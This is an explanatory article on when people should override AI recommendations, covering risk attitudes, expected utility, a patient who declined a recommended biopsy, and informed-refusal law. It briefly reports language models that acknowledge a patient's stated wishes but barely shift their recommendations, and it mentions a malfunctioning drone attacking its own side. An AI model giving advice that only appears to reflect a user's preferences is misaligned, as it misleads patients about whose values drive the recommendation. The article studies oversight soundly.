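# Human Override of AI Recommendations in Risk Management: Patients, Military Commanders and Racing Skippers

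## What an AI recommendation contains and what it means to override it

A human overrides an AI recommendation when the person responsible for an outcome rejects, changes or stops what an AI system proposes or is already doing. The responsible person is the one who has the authority to decide and answers for the result. These decisions are part of risk management, the practice of choosing among options whose results nobody can know in advance. A recommendation here means an output that proposes an action, such as operating, firing or changing course. Many AI outputs give only facts or probabilities, such as an 8 percent chance that a shadow on a scan is a tumour.

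In *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples* (2025), published in the US National Academy of Engineering's magazine *The Bridge*, Stanford engineering professor Elisabeth Paté-Cornell argues that information should be neutral about preferences but that a decision cannot be. Any proposal to act under uncertainty reflects a view of which losses matter most and how much risk is worth taking, even if nobody chose that view deliberately. Her examples include a patient who declines a surgical test, a commander facing a drone attack and a skipper in a sailing race.

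### How a preference gets into the advice

A yes-or-no diagnosis is the simplest case. Let q be the probability that a patient has pneumonia. Treating a healthy patient causes a loss of c_FP (for "false positive"), and failing to treat a sick one causes a larger loss, c_FN (for "false negative"). The expected loss is (1 − q)·c_FP with treatment and q·c_FN without it, so treatment is the better choice when q exceeds c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN). *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) uses this threshold to separate what a system learns from what a person wants.

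*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) discusses a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays in which a missed case counts 99 times as heavily as a false alarm, so the threshold for treatment is a 1 in 100 probability of pneumonia. A patient who tolerates the treatment badly might put the ratio at 9 to 1, which would raise the threshold to 1 in 10. An X-ray with a 5 percent probability of pneumonia would then lead to "treat" under the first ratio and "do not treat" under the second.

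The preference can also enter during training, where it is harder to see. Developers often penalize the model more for missing a sick patient than for raising a false alarm. With the common method that Gans analyses, the output is then no longer q but w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q)), where w₁ and w₀ are the weights on the two kinds of error. At 99 to 1, a true probability of 5 percent comes out as 84 percent. A physician who knew the weights could recover the 5 percent, but one who did not would take 84 percent as the chance that the patient is sick, although most of that figure reflects a judgment about how much worse one error is than the other. Paté-Cornell's distinction between information and decisions is clear in principle, but someone still has to establish which one a given number represents.

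Weighted training can also make predictions worse. Autor and colleagues trained the same X-ray model with the 99-to-1 weights and without them, in the second case applying the weights to the finished predictions. The model trained without weights did better even by the weighted measure, at every stage of training and in every run. Their explanation is that a model rewarded for inflating all its predictions gains less from learning the fine differences between patients. Gans points out that if training blurs those differences far enough, no later adjustment can restore them. But he adds that turning a probability into a decision takes effort, and people who cannot do it well may be better off with a system that has the preference built in. This may well apply to someone with seconds to act or no training in probability.

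### Expected utility, risk attitude and a small gamble

Error costs record how bad each result is. They leave open how a person feels about exposure to uncertainty as such, and for that Paté-Cornell relies on expected utility theory. A utility function U(x) assigns a value to each possible outcome x. The expected utility of an option is the average of those values, weighted by their probabilities:

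EU = p₁U(x₁) + p₂U(x₂) + … + pₙU(xₙ)

The best option for a given person is the one with the highest expected utility on that person's own function.

Risk attitude is the shape of that function. Paté-Cornell defines it at any level x as −U″(x)/U′(x). U′ measures how much one more dollar adds to utility, and U″ measures how quickly that addition changes as the dollars accumulate. Dividing U″ by U′ removes the arbitrary scale of U, so two analysts who use different scales for the same person get the same number. A positive value means the person is risk averse and will give up some expected gain to avoid uncertainty. Zero means the person is indifferent to risk, and a negative value means the person will pay to take it.

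Analysts often use the exponential utility function U(x) = 1 − e^(−x/R), because its risk aversion, measured by −U″/U′, equals 1/R at every level of x. R is the person's risk tolerance, in dollars, so a larger R means less risk aversion.

A coin toss that pays $100 on heads and costs $50 on tails gains $25 on average. Its certainty equivalent is the sure gain or loss that a person finds as good or bad as the toss. For exponential utility, this equals −R times the natural logarithm of the average of e^(−x/R), where x is the outcome and R is the person's risk tolerance. With R = $50, heads gives e^(−2) = 0.135 and tails gives e^(1) = 2.718. Their average is 1.427, its logarithm is 0.355, and the certainty equivalent is a loss of $17.77.

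| Risk tolerance R | Certainty equivalent of the toss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | −$17.77 | Refuse |
| $100 | −$0.83 | Refuse, by a hair |
| $500 | +$19.40 | Accept |
| Unlimited (risk neutral) | +$25.00 | Accept |

A person with the lowest tolerance in the table would pay almost $18 to get out of the toss, while a person with a tolerance of $500 would want more than $19 to give it up, even though they agree completely about the coin. If an AI system with a built-in tolerance of $500 advises the more cautious person, it will recommend a gamble that this person should refuse.

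Most people do not know their own risk tolerance, R, but they can estimate it. *Risk tolerance*, from Decision Science News, passes on a one-question test from Bob Clemen, who wrote a textbook on decisions: what is the largest x for which a person would accept an even chance of winning x or losing half of x? R is about 1.04 times the answer. *Interpretation of the Risk Tolerance Coefficient in Terms of Maximum Acceptable Loss* gives a rule for larger stakes. If someone faces a 1-in-20 chance of total loss and the most they would tolerate losing is L, their R is L/3. Exponential utility never exceeds 1, however large the prize, so the gamble can be acceptable only while e^(L/R)/20 is at most 1, which holds until L reaches about three times R.

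Companies have risk tolerances too. *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes* (Smith, 2004) recounts that the decision analyst Ronald Howard interviewed top executives and typically found a risk tolerance of about one-sixth of the book value of the firm's equity. By that rule, a firm with $600 million in equity would have an R of about $100 million, and its managers would accept gambles with the firm's money that none of them would take with their own.

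### Paté-Cornell's argument

Paté-Cornell begins from the point that someone can generally check whether a fact in an AI system is right, but not whether a risk attitude is, because there is no "right" risk attitude. Checking the information is her first step, since bias can enter through the selection of training data, the processing and the reader's interpretation. Two people can have different risk attitudes, as the two in the table do, without either having made a mistake.

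The recommendation still has to contain some attitude to risk, which can come from several sources. The analyst who builds the system may have to choose a value without knowing who will use it. The system may serve a group whose members have different utilities, or it may have learned the pattern of decisions that many other people made in other circumstances. In her medical example, the source is apparently a rule for the general population, with a degree of caution meant to protect patients on average. None of these sources has any particular connection to the person reading the advice.

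The advice can therefore be wrong for this person even when every fact in it is right. Paté-Cornell thinks most people do not distinguish between the facts behind a recommendation and the preferences in it, and adopt the proposal because they know the system has more information than they do. That is a good reason to accept the system's probabilities, but a much weaker reason to accept someone else's appetite for risk.

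She prefers to find out both the risk attitude built into the system and the decision-maker's own, then adjust the system to match the decision-maker. Overriding the system is the remaining option when nobody has done this, or when the decision-maker's attitude has since changed.

Many philosophers accept the premise that no single risk attitude is correct for everyone. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) reports that a growing number of decision theorists hold that rational people may be more or less risk-averse, and may choose differently even if they value every outcome identically. It is less clear whether an AI system must therefore copy its user's attitude. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, distinguish two views of an AI that acts for someone. If it is a proxy, it should replicate the user's risk attitude, as a personal assistant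 does, whereas if it is an off-the-shelf tool, it should have an attitude that its developers set or tightly limit to get good results. Paté-Cornell's argument assumes something close to the proxy view.

There is a reasonable case for the tool's risk neutrality. An institution with the reserves to play a hundred rounds of the coin toss described above would have less than a one in a thousand chance of an overall loss, so it has reason to accept a gamble that a single person might sensibly refuse. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* centres on whether artificial agents should be designed to be risk neutral in this way. Mogensen's *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* examines an argument for a different default, that someone choosing for another person should defer to that person's risk attitude if it is known and otherwise lean towards caution. A developer who followed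 that principle could still produce advice that is too cautious for a given user. Both defaults leave room for an override because they set the risk attitude before the particular user is known.

When the responsible person is choosing for others, as a commander or company manager does, their own attitude to risk may not be the one that counts. Smith describes a corporate solution called the "subscription model", in which the firm declares its utility curve and employees agree to adopt it when they join. An employee who rejected an AI's proposal out of personal nervousness would be departing from the firm's attitude, and the override would introduce the mismatch it is supposed to correct.

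### What her assumptions leave out

Paté-Cornell explicitly assumes that the system is rational in the sense of expected utility theory, often with a utility function that analysts have written into it, and that every outcome is measured in a single unit such as dollars. This is a familiar starting point. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a prominent approach in AI research, with roots in rational choice theory, defines human values in terms of preferences.

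Many current systems, including large language models, have no line of code that sets their risk tolerance. A language model's advice can still lean systematically towards safer or riskier options, as *Measuring risk preferences in large language models using adaptive binary search* warns in connection with disaster management. An analyst then has to infer the attitude from the model's choices. Paté-Cornell's earlier paper, *Preferences in AI Algorithms* (*Risk Analysis*, 2024), addresses this problem. *Artificial Intelligence for Risk Analysis and the Risks of AI*, by Bier, Borgonovo and colleagues, summarises that paper and lists among its open questions how to identify the risk attitude that a tool implies and how to communicate or modify the results before anyone uses them.

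Using a single unit is a larger simplification. Surgery involves pain, time, money, scars and months of life, and people differ in how much of one they would give up for another. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* gives the example of algorithms that recommend whichever treatment maximises life expectancy, when a patient may prefer the one that minimises pain. That patient could be exactly as risk-averse as the algorithm and still have a different goal. Paté-Cornell acknowledges that a person's risk attitude may differ between attributes. Someone might gamble freely with savings but not at all with eyesight, and one value of R could not represent both attitudes.

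Expected utility theory may also fail to fit the human's preferences. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite two choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the first, people choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Most take the certain $1 million. In the second, they choose between an 11 percent chance of $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. Most take the gamble on $5 million. With U($0) set to zero, the first choice implies that 0.11·U($1 million) is greater than 0.10·U($5 million), and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function can produce both choices.

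No value of R therefore describes someone with the Allais pattern, and no setting of the system will always reproduce that person's choices. People disagree about whether an override then improves the decision. Defenders of expected utility regard the pattern as an error and would count the machine's consistency as a benefit. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that people are rarely expected-utility maximisers, and that an AI acting on their behalf has to deal with them as they are. They also define risk aversion differently, as something separate from utility, whereas Paté-Cornell represents it by the curvature of U. On either definition, the system has to take account of the person's attitude to risk.

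### Four reasons for a right to override

A mismatch of preferences is one reason to let a person make the final decision. The literature contains three others, which require different evidence.

A person may accept the facts behind a recommendation but override it because they want a different outcome or are willing to take more or less risk. Outsiders can ask whether the person understood the options, but they cannot show from the outcome that the preference was mistaken. Adjusting the system to the person's preferences would, at least in theory, remove this reason for overriding it.

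One reason to override an AI is private information, meaning relevant facts that the person has and the AI lacks, such as a family medical history or the sight of a rival boat in trouble. The override then rests on a factual belief that may be wrong. Others can check that belief against what turned out to be true, and over many decisions they can see whether such beliefs improved the choices people made. Giving the AI the missing facts would remove this reason for overriding it.

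**Malfunction.** Sensors fail, software runs in conditions its designers did not foresee, and an adversary may tamper with the data. Paté-Cornell mentions that an autonomous drone might attack its own side. To override a malfunctioning system, a person must be able to notice that something is wrong and stop it, but needs no special preference or knowledge. Greater reliability makes malfunctions rarer but does not eliminate them, and people find a fault harder to notice after a long period without one.

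**Accountability.** A person who must answer for an outcome needs some power over it, however accurate the system is. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash, for an arrangement in which clinicians and patients take the blame for an opaque machine's failures. Accountability is the easiest of the four grounds to abuse, because an organisation can give someone nominal power to override mainly to have someone to blame.

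One decision can rest on several of these grounds at once, and the person may not separate them. A patient who says a procedure "isn't right for me" may mean she fears the pain, knows something about her body, or distrusts the software. To judge whether the refusal is sound, a physician has to find out which of these reasons she has.

### Forms of override and the position of the human

The simplest way to override a recommendation is to reject it, as when a system proposes an operation and the patient declines. A person can also modify the recommendation by following it later or in a milder form. Seeking a second opinion suspends the recommendation without yet replacing it, and is often how an override begins. If the system is already acting, a person can override it by stopping it.

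In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat these acts as part of human oversight, which they define as deliberate monitoring and intervention to reduce the risks of an AI system in a specific task. Interventions include correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case and escalating a decision to someone else. In their radiology example, a radiologist changes an AI-generated report for one patient, and a clinical lead may suspend the tool for a whole group of conditions. They also count retraining and redesign as interventions, though these change later recommendations and come too late to help the current patient.

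A formal right to override a recommendation is not enough. According to Gaube and colleagues, a person must also understand that action is necessary and have the control to carry it out. Understanding depends on whether the relevant signs are available and whether the person detects them and reads them correctly. Control depends on the person's authority, skill and willingness, and on whether an intervention is feasible within the time and cost the situation allows. The researchers warn that without these conditions, people can be responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so.

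A system with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves each action, so a distracted supervisor causes delay. With a human on the loop, the system acts without prior approval while a person watches and can stop actions already under way. Errors get through if that person is distracted. Kandikatla and Radeljić add a human in command, who keeps ultimate authority over the system and its objectives.

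Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend the on-the-loop position for low-risk work, such as processing non-serious side-effect reports in clinical trials, and closer involvement where an error could do serious harm. They concede that review takes time and may slow urgent decisions. Urgency can make their scheme hard to apply, because the tasks that leave no time for approval are sometimes the most dangerous. For autonomous drones, Paté-Cornell asks only that a decision-maker can observe the attacks and stop them, which is the same position that Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend for processing non-serious side-effect reports.

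### When overriding improves the result

A person who can override a recommendation can make two kinds of error. A missed override is following a recommendation that the person should have rejected, often because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A false override is rejecting a recommendation that the person should have followed. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, like a radar operator telling aircraft from noise, and note that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases.

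A short formula puts the two errors on one scale. It is a piece of bookkeeping for comparing the cases of the patient, the commander, the skipper and others, and it does not come from Paté-Cornell or any other published source:

V = a·d·G − (1 − a)·f·H − c

V is the average value per recommendation of having the right to override, compared with always following the system. The share of advice that is wrong for the person is a, and d is the chance that the person overrides such advice. G is the loss avoided by doing so. The chance that the person overrides good advice is f, and H is the resulting loss. The loss from time spent checking is c. "Wrong for the person" means wrong by that person's own utility function, given everything knowable at the time, since a reasonable decision can still turn out badly.

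Suppose a person catches 60 percent of the wrong recommendations and rejects 5 percent of the good ones, with G = 100, H = 40 and c = 0.5. If 5 percent of the advice is wrong, then in 1,000 recommendations they correct 30 of the 50 wrong ones, which gains 3,000 units. They also reject an average of 47.5 of the 950 good ones, which loses 1,900 units. Checking uses another 500. The net gain is 600 units, or 0.6 per recommendation, so V is +0.6.

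If the system improves until only 2 percent of its advice is wrong, the same person, with the same skill, corrects only 12 recommendations, which gains 1,200 units, and spoils 49, which loses 1,960. After subtracting 500 for checking, V is −1.26, so the person's overrides now do more harm than good. V is zero at an error rate of about 4 percent. For V to be positive at 2 percent, the person would have to cut false overrides from 5 percent to below 1.8 percent, or override only where more is at stake. For example, raising G from 100 to 250 brings V to +0.54.

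The formula also shows that the AI's accuracy alone does not determine V. Improving the facts lowers the part of a that comes from factual error, but not the part that comes from a mismatch in preferences. A person whose risk attitude is close to the one built into the system may face an a of 2 percent, while someone with a very different attitude faces 20 percent using the same system. The value of d is also likely to change as systems improve, because the remaining errors tend to be hard to spot. A hospital or an army that wants to estimate V therefore needs figures for its own people at their own task, since a published accuracy score for the AI covers at most one part of a.

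V counts only results, so it gives no weight to any value that the right to decide may have in itself. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* warns that AI involvement can threaten a patient's autonomy and dignity when it displaces the patient's own values. A competent adult may refuse an operation that would probably help, and most people would think it wrong to operate anyway, even if such refusals leave patients worse off on average.

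## A patient who declined the surgical biopsy an AI recommended

In Paté-Cornell's medical example, a woman had a mammogram, an X-ray examination for breast cancer. The result was essentially negative, apart from a minor problem with the imaging. She agreed to a needle biopsy, in which a doctor draws out a small sample of tissue. This was also negative, but the image was still a little unclear. An AI system then recommended a surgical biopsy based on the image, its mild uncertainty and her age. The woman got a second medical opinion and declined. Twenty-five years later she has no cancer, and Paté-Cornell concludes that "her decision turned out to be the right one".

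The woman declined the biopsy for several reasons. She had better information about her health and her family's medical history than the system had, as well as an opinion from an expert with access to the image. She was wary of the pain and possible infection from an operation. She also realised that she was less risk averse than the system, whose recommendations were cautious to protect patients. Paté-Cornell adds that the woman had her own view of how much a distant harm should count against an immediate one. A small calculation can separate the reasons that concern facts from those that concern what she wanted.

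### The decision in numbers

The following numbers are invented, not taken from the real case, and losses are in arbitrary units. Surgery brings a certain loss of 8, which covers the pain, the recovery and the chance of infection, and it settles whether the woman has cancer. Declining brings no loss if she is healthy. If both earlier tests missed a cancer, declining brings a loss of 500, because she will discover it later, when it is harder to treat. The probability p that both tests missed a cancer is 1 percent.

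The average loss from declining is 5, so a risk-neutral person would decline. For a risk-averse person with exponential utility, the certainty equivalent of declining, written as a loss, is

C = R·ln(1 − p + p·e^(L/R))

where L is the possible loss of 500 and R is the risk tolerance. For a cautious system with R = 500, e^(L/R) is 2.718, the expression in brackets is 1.0172, and C is about 8.5. That is worse than the 8 for surgery, so the system recommends surgery. For a patient with R = 1,000, C is about 6.5 and she should decline, although she accepts every fact the system relies on.

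Now suppose she has the same risk tolerance as the system, but her history lowers the probability of a missed cancer to 0.5 percent. C falls to about 4.3, so even the cautious system would recommend declining the biopsy if it had that information.

| Situation | Cost of declining | Cost of surgery | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's assumptions: R = 500, p = 1% | 8.5 | 8 | Surgery |
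| She tolerates more risk: R = 1,000 | 6.5 | 8 | Decline |
| Her history lowers the odds: p = 0.5% | 4.3 | 8 | Decline |
| She minds surgery more: a loss of 10 | 8.5 | 10 | Decline |
| She tolerates more risk, but p is really 2% | 12.9 | 8 | Surgery |

In the fourth row, the patient is as cautious as the system but dislikes operations more, so they differ in preference and not in risk attitude. Discounting can also favour declining. If she would discover the cancer in five years and discounts future harm by 3 percent a year, the loss of 500 shrinks to 431 and C falls to 6.8.

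A doctor could find out why the patient overrode the AI by asking whether she would still decline the biopsy if the system's 1 percent figure were correct. If she would, her reason is a preference, and more facts about her family will not change her answer. If she would not, she is relying on private information, and someone should check it. In Paté-Cornell's account, the woman had both kinds of reason and either could have been enough, so a reader cannot tell which one led her to decline.

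The calculation also suggests that a difference in risk attitude matters only in borderline cases. Surgery is the better choice once p exceeds 0.94 percent with R = 500, or 1.24 percent with R = 1,000. The system's recommendation and the patient's choice differ only when p is between those two figures. A slightly unclear image after two negative tests could fall in that range, but an obvious tumour would not.

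### How she could have been wrong

The part of her decision based on information could have been mistaken. A fact halves a 1 percent probability only if it is about half as common among women with a missed cancer as among women without one. A healthy family history may or may not be that informative. A patient can also easily count the same evidence twice by lowering the 1 percent because "both tests were clear," when that figure already accounts for the negative mammogram and needle biopsy.

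Paté-Cornell concedes that the woman was not in the best position to judge the chance that the tests had missed a cancer (a false negative). The second opinion was therefore probably the strongest factual support for her decision. The last row of the table shows that if the true probability was 2 percent, declining was a mistake even for someone with her higher tolerance for risk.

Her 25 years without cancer are weak evidence about whether declining was sensible. Of every 1,000 women who declined, 995 would have no missed cancer if p was 0.5 percent, and 980 would if p was 2 percent, so almost all of them would have a good outcome whether or not declining was sensible. A new cancer fifteen years later would not have proved her wrong either, because it would have been unrelated to the unclear image.

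People tend to judge decisions by how they turn out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with heart disease could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients died from it. When a physician chose the operation, the average rating was 0.85 if the man survived and −0.05 if he died, although the students had the same information about the odds in both versions. When the patient chose, the difference was smaller, 1.00 against 0.75, but in a similar case about liver surgery the ratings were 1.05 and 0.35.

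Twenty students is a small sample, and each saw both versions, so some remembered and repeated their earlier answers. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The gap was larger, at 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. It was still 0.64 among participants who said outcomes should not count.

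Baron and Hershey allow one legitimate use of an outcome. If an observer does not know what the decision-maker knew, a good result is some evidence that the decision-maker had the probabilities right, but no evidence about the decision-maker's utilities. The woman's good health is therefore very slight evidence that she judged the odds correctly, but it does not show whether she was right to mind surgery as much as she did.

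The case is also old. Counting back 25 years from Paté-Cornell's article puts the decision in about 2000, long before the deep-learning systems that now read mammograms. She does not name the system the patient's doctors used. The case illustrates well how a patient can disagree with an AI recommendation, but it is not evidence about the quality of current AI advice.

### Informed consent and informed refusal

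*Truman v. Thomas*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 1980, concerned Rena Truman, who died of cervical cancer in 1970, aged 30. Her family doctor, Claude Thomas, testified that he had often told her she needed a Pap smear, a test for early signs of the disease, and that she had refused at least twice because of the cost. Expert witnesses said that a smear at any time between 1964 and 1969 would probably have revealed the tumour in time to save her life. No AI was involved, but the case is as vivid an example of declining a test as Paté-Cornell's, and it supports the opposite conclusion.

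The two choices were very different, however. A Pap smear carries almost no risk. In the invented units used above, it might count as a loss of 0.1 instead of 8, and even a risk-neutral patient should then accept it for a 1-in-1,000 chance of avoiding a loss of 500. Truman also seems to have decided without knowing the danger of going without the test. Thomas admitted he had never specifically told her about it, because he thought it was widely known.

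A jury cleared Thomas, but the Supreme Court reversed the verdict four to three because the jury never got to consider whether he should have explained the danger. The majority reasoned that patients who reject a procedure know no more medicine than those who accept it, so they need the information just as much. A doctor must explain the consequences of going without a risk-free test once the patient indicates that she will decline it, and should always explain them when the test itself is risky, as a surgical biopsy is. The dissenting judges objected that doctors would spend most of their day explaining tests to healthy people.

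The court rejected a proposed rule that would have made doctors liable for failing to perform a smear, because the patient must ultimately decide, and it did not say that Thomas should have insisted on one. In a later opinion, *Moore v PMMG*, a court credited the case with establishing the doctrine of "informed refusal". This is the counterpart of the more familiar doctrine of informed consent, under which a patient's agreement to treatment is valid only if she knows what she is agreeing to.

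The UK Supreme Court set out the reasons for this right more fully in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery was diabetic and pregnant, and had a 9 to 10 percent risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders become stuck during birth. Her doctor did not mention the risk, as was her policy, because women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. Mrs Montgomery gave birth vaginally and the baby was injured. The court found that she would probably have chosen a caesarean if the doctor had told her.

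The judgment states that an adult of sound mind is entitled to decide which, if any, of the available treatments to undergo. Doctors must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The court refused to reduce this test to a percentage. It cited an Australian case in which a patient who was already blind in one eye faced a risk of blindness in the other, and so stood to lose far more than other patients with the same probability of harm.

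The court's reasoning closely resembles Paté-Cornell's distinction between information and decisions. Working out the options and their dangers is a matter of medical skill, but deciding which dangers to accept is not, because the answer may depend on things outside medicine. The patient must therefore have the right to override the AI, as well as the doctor. A radiologist can correct an AI's estimate of p, but has no special knowledge of how much this woman dreads an operation or how well she lives with uncertainty. If only the doctor could reject the recommendation, the patient would be subject to the doctor's preferences instead of those built into the AI.

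Doctors' own preferences vary a good deal. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 physicians 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options that favoured different values, such as respecting a patient's wishes or avoiding harm. In 24 of the 50, no more than 70 percent of the physicians chose the same option. The researchers also gave each dilemma to 12 language models, ten times per model. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82 percent of cases, and its answers were no less consistent where the physicians were divided.

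That comparison is a little unfair to the models, since each physician answered only once and might have been just as consistent if asked ten times. Most of the models' priorities also fell within the physicians' range. But a patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can find another doctor, while if every clinic uses the same model, a second opinion may reflect the same priorities. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* describes the danger as a return to paternalism, in which the computer is assumed to know best.

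The right has limits. A doctor can treat an unconscious patient in an emergency without a discussion, and can withhold information that would seriously damage the patient's health. The court in *Montgomery* warned that doctors must not use the second exception to stop patients from making choices the doctors consider unwise. It also noted that Lord Templeman, a judge in an earlier case, had accepted a patient's right to make even an irrational judgment. The woman with the unclear mammogram was therefore entitled to decline even if her arithmetic was wrong.

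The court addressed several objections to this approach. Some patients would rather trust their doctor than hear everything that might go wrong, and the court agreed that they may decline the discussion. It thought short consultations made a legal duty more necessary, because the duty obliges hurried doctors to stop and talk. It also responded to the worry about more lawsuits, saying that patients who understand the risks and choose for themselves may be less inclined to sue.

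### Predictions or preferences

A patient's right to decide is most useful when she knows what she wants. In *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Bundorf and Polyakova (2022) divide a medical decision into predictions, the probability of each outcome, and preferences, the value the patient puts on each outcome. They expect AI to be very helpful with predictions. Preferences are harder, partly because many patients have not formed any about outcomes they have never experienced. A woman who has never had surgery may not know how much she would mind it.

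Bundorf and Polyakova consider two ways software could supply the missing preferences. It could look at what similar people chose and how satisfied they were, as shopping sites do. This works only if those people chose well, but they remark that people who chose well would not have needed advice. Or it could apply an expert's preferences to everyone, which removes the differences between patients that the advice was supposed to reflect. They conclude that AI will complement many physicians as long as it predicts patients' preferences poorly, and that doctors will spend more of their time helping patients work out what they want.

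*How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?* (Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale, 2019) reports a randomised trial of algorithmic advice about health insurance, not treatment. The participants were 1,185 older Californians choosing a prescription drug plan. One group saw each plan's estimated cost for their own medicines and its official quality rating. Another group also saw a score out of 100 for each plan, with the top three marked as recommended. The score combined the cost and the rating, so it added only a view of how much each should matter. A control group received links to public resources.

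In the control group, 28 percent of people switched plans. Information alone raised that by 1 percentage point, which could easily have been chance, while information with a recommendation raised it by 8 points. The difference between these two effects was significant only at the 10 percent level. People who received the recommendation were also more likely than the control group to spend over an hour on the decision, and they chose plans with expected savings that were $94 higher on average.

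The published version of the study, *How Do Consumers Interact with Digital Expert Advice?* (2024), then estimates how much people valued each feature. People who took in the advice would pay 37 percent less for an extra quality star than people who had only the information, and 14 percent less for the most popular brand. The advice changed their apparent preferences as well as their knowledge of the plans.

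It is hard to say whether this was good for them. Someone who had been overpaying for a familiar name may have found out what they cared about, or may have adopted the priorities built into the software. They did not just do as they were told. The share who ended up in a recommended plan rose by only 5 or 6 points with either version of the tool, and the trial could not rule out chance as the cause. Even so, the result complicates the idea of a patient who compares the priorities built into an AI with her own. If she sees "surgery recommended" before she has thought about what matters to her, her preferences may already have moved towards those priorities. A doctor could reduce that risk by asking what matters to her before showing her the recommendation.

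The trial also found that the people least likely to sign up were those whose choices the advice would probably have changed most. Hospital patients may be less able to avoid the advice, because their doctor can give it to them whether or not they asked for it. The volunteers were also wealthier and more comfortable with computers than most Americans their age, and choosing an insurance plan is much less frightening than choosing whether to have an operation. The size of the effect could be quite different for a patient worried about cancer.

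There is still little direct evidence from medicine. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* cites a review of 39 publications on AI in collaborative care planning, which were too varied to combine into one estimate of the effect. In a second review, of 26 studies, patients often found AI decision aids understandable and useful, while clinicians worried about outdated information and omitted risk factors. The woman with the mammogram believed she could supply this kind of missing risk factor.

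### What a patient would need to be told

Paté-Cornell says that to take the surgical recommendation seriously, the woman needed to know both the basis of the system's information and the preferences behind its advice. She adds that patients seldom have access to either. Their doctors may be no better informed. In *Two different aspects of biases in the use of AI* (2023), she had noted that doctors do not always know what goes into automatic decisions, and recommended that descriptions of AI systems show their risk attitudes and how to change them.

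In the mammography case, a useful description would start with the estimated probability of a missed cancer and the patient facts used to estimate it, so she could see whether her family history was already included. It would also list the harms the system counted, because a system that ignored pain and recovery would recommend surgery too readily for almost anyone. Finally, it would give the probability at which the recommendation would change.

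That last figure is easy to explain without mathematics. With the invented numbers, the cautious system recommends surgery if 10 in every 1,000 women with results like hers have a missed cancer, but not if 9 do. A patient with the higher risk tolerance would want surgery only if at least 13 in 1,000 did. The figure doesn't show why the system is cautious, because a risk-neutral system that assigned surgery a harm of 4.7 instead of 8 would have the same threshold. A patient would need more information to tell whether the system is averse to uncertainty or just gives little weight to the pain of surgery.

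Knowing the system's general goal is not enough either. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* discusses Alice, a patient who would accept discomfort to live long enough to see her granddaughter born. An AI trained to maximise years of life might recommend chemotherapy even if it calculated that she would still die before the birth, and the treatment would then be pointless to her. To judge whether the advice suits her, she and her clinician also need the reasons for the recommendation.

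A symposium on AI in healthcare has proposed "Values In the Model" labels, similar to nutrition labels. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) reported that nobody had the data to fill them in and made a first attempt with four language models. When no patient preference was stated, GPT-5.2 recommended the most aggressive treatment, scoring 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. GPT-5.2 scored 4.0 on a heart case and 3.0 on a cancer case, so a single label for the whole model would have been misleading.

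Basu then added statements of what the patient wanted, such as preferring quality of life to length of life. The models acknowledged the statement every time, but their scores moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. Basu reports this as 3 to 7 percent of the possible shift, but on a scale with a four-point range it is 13 to 27 percent, which agrees with the index in the same paper. The experiment was a pilot that used only two patient cases, ran each combination once and relied on the models to score their own aggressiveness. The makers of these models have since released newer ones. Still, advice that mentions a patient's wishes may not reflect them.

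*Ethics of AI in Medicine* points out that medical professionals often leave their value judgments unspoken, and that building and testing an AI system is an opportunity to state them. It would therefore be wrong to compare AI with an ideal doctor who explains every value judgment. An outsider could at least inspect a threshold in software, if the developer disclosed it, whereas few doctors could say at exactly what probability they would stop recommending a biopsy.

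Disclosure can also overwhelm people. *Montgomery* requires a dialogue that the patient can understand, and the court said that a doctor does not fulfil this duty by bombarding the patient with technical information or routinely demanding a signature on a consent form. A printout of model parameters would therefore not be enough. The woman in Paté-Cornell's example needed to hear what the biopsy would involve, how likely a missed cancer was, and how small that risk would have to be before the system stopped recommending the biopsy.

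## Physicians deciding whether to trust a diagnostic AI

A patient can decide how much she minds an operation, but she usually relies on a physician to judge whether an AI's estimate of her risk is believable. That judgment concerns facts, so researchers can count how often physicians were right to reject an AI's output. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them.

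### Meehl and the broken leg

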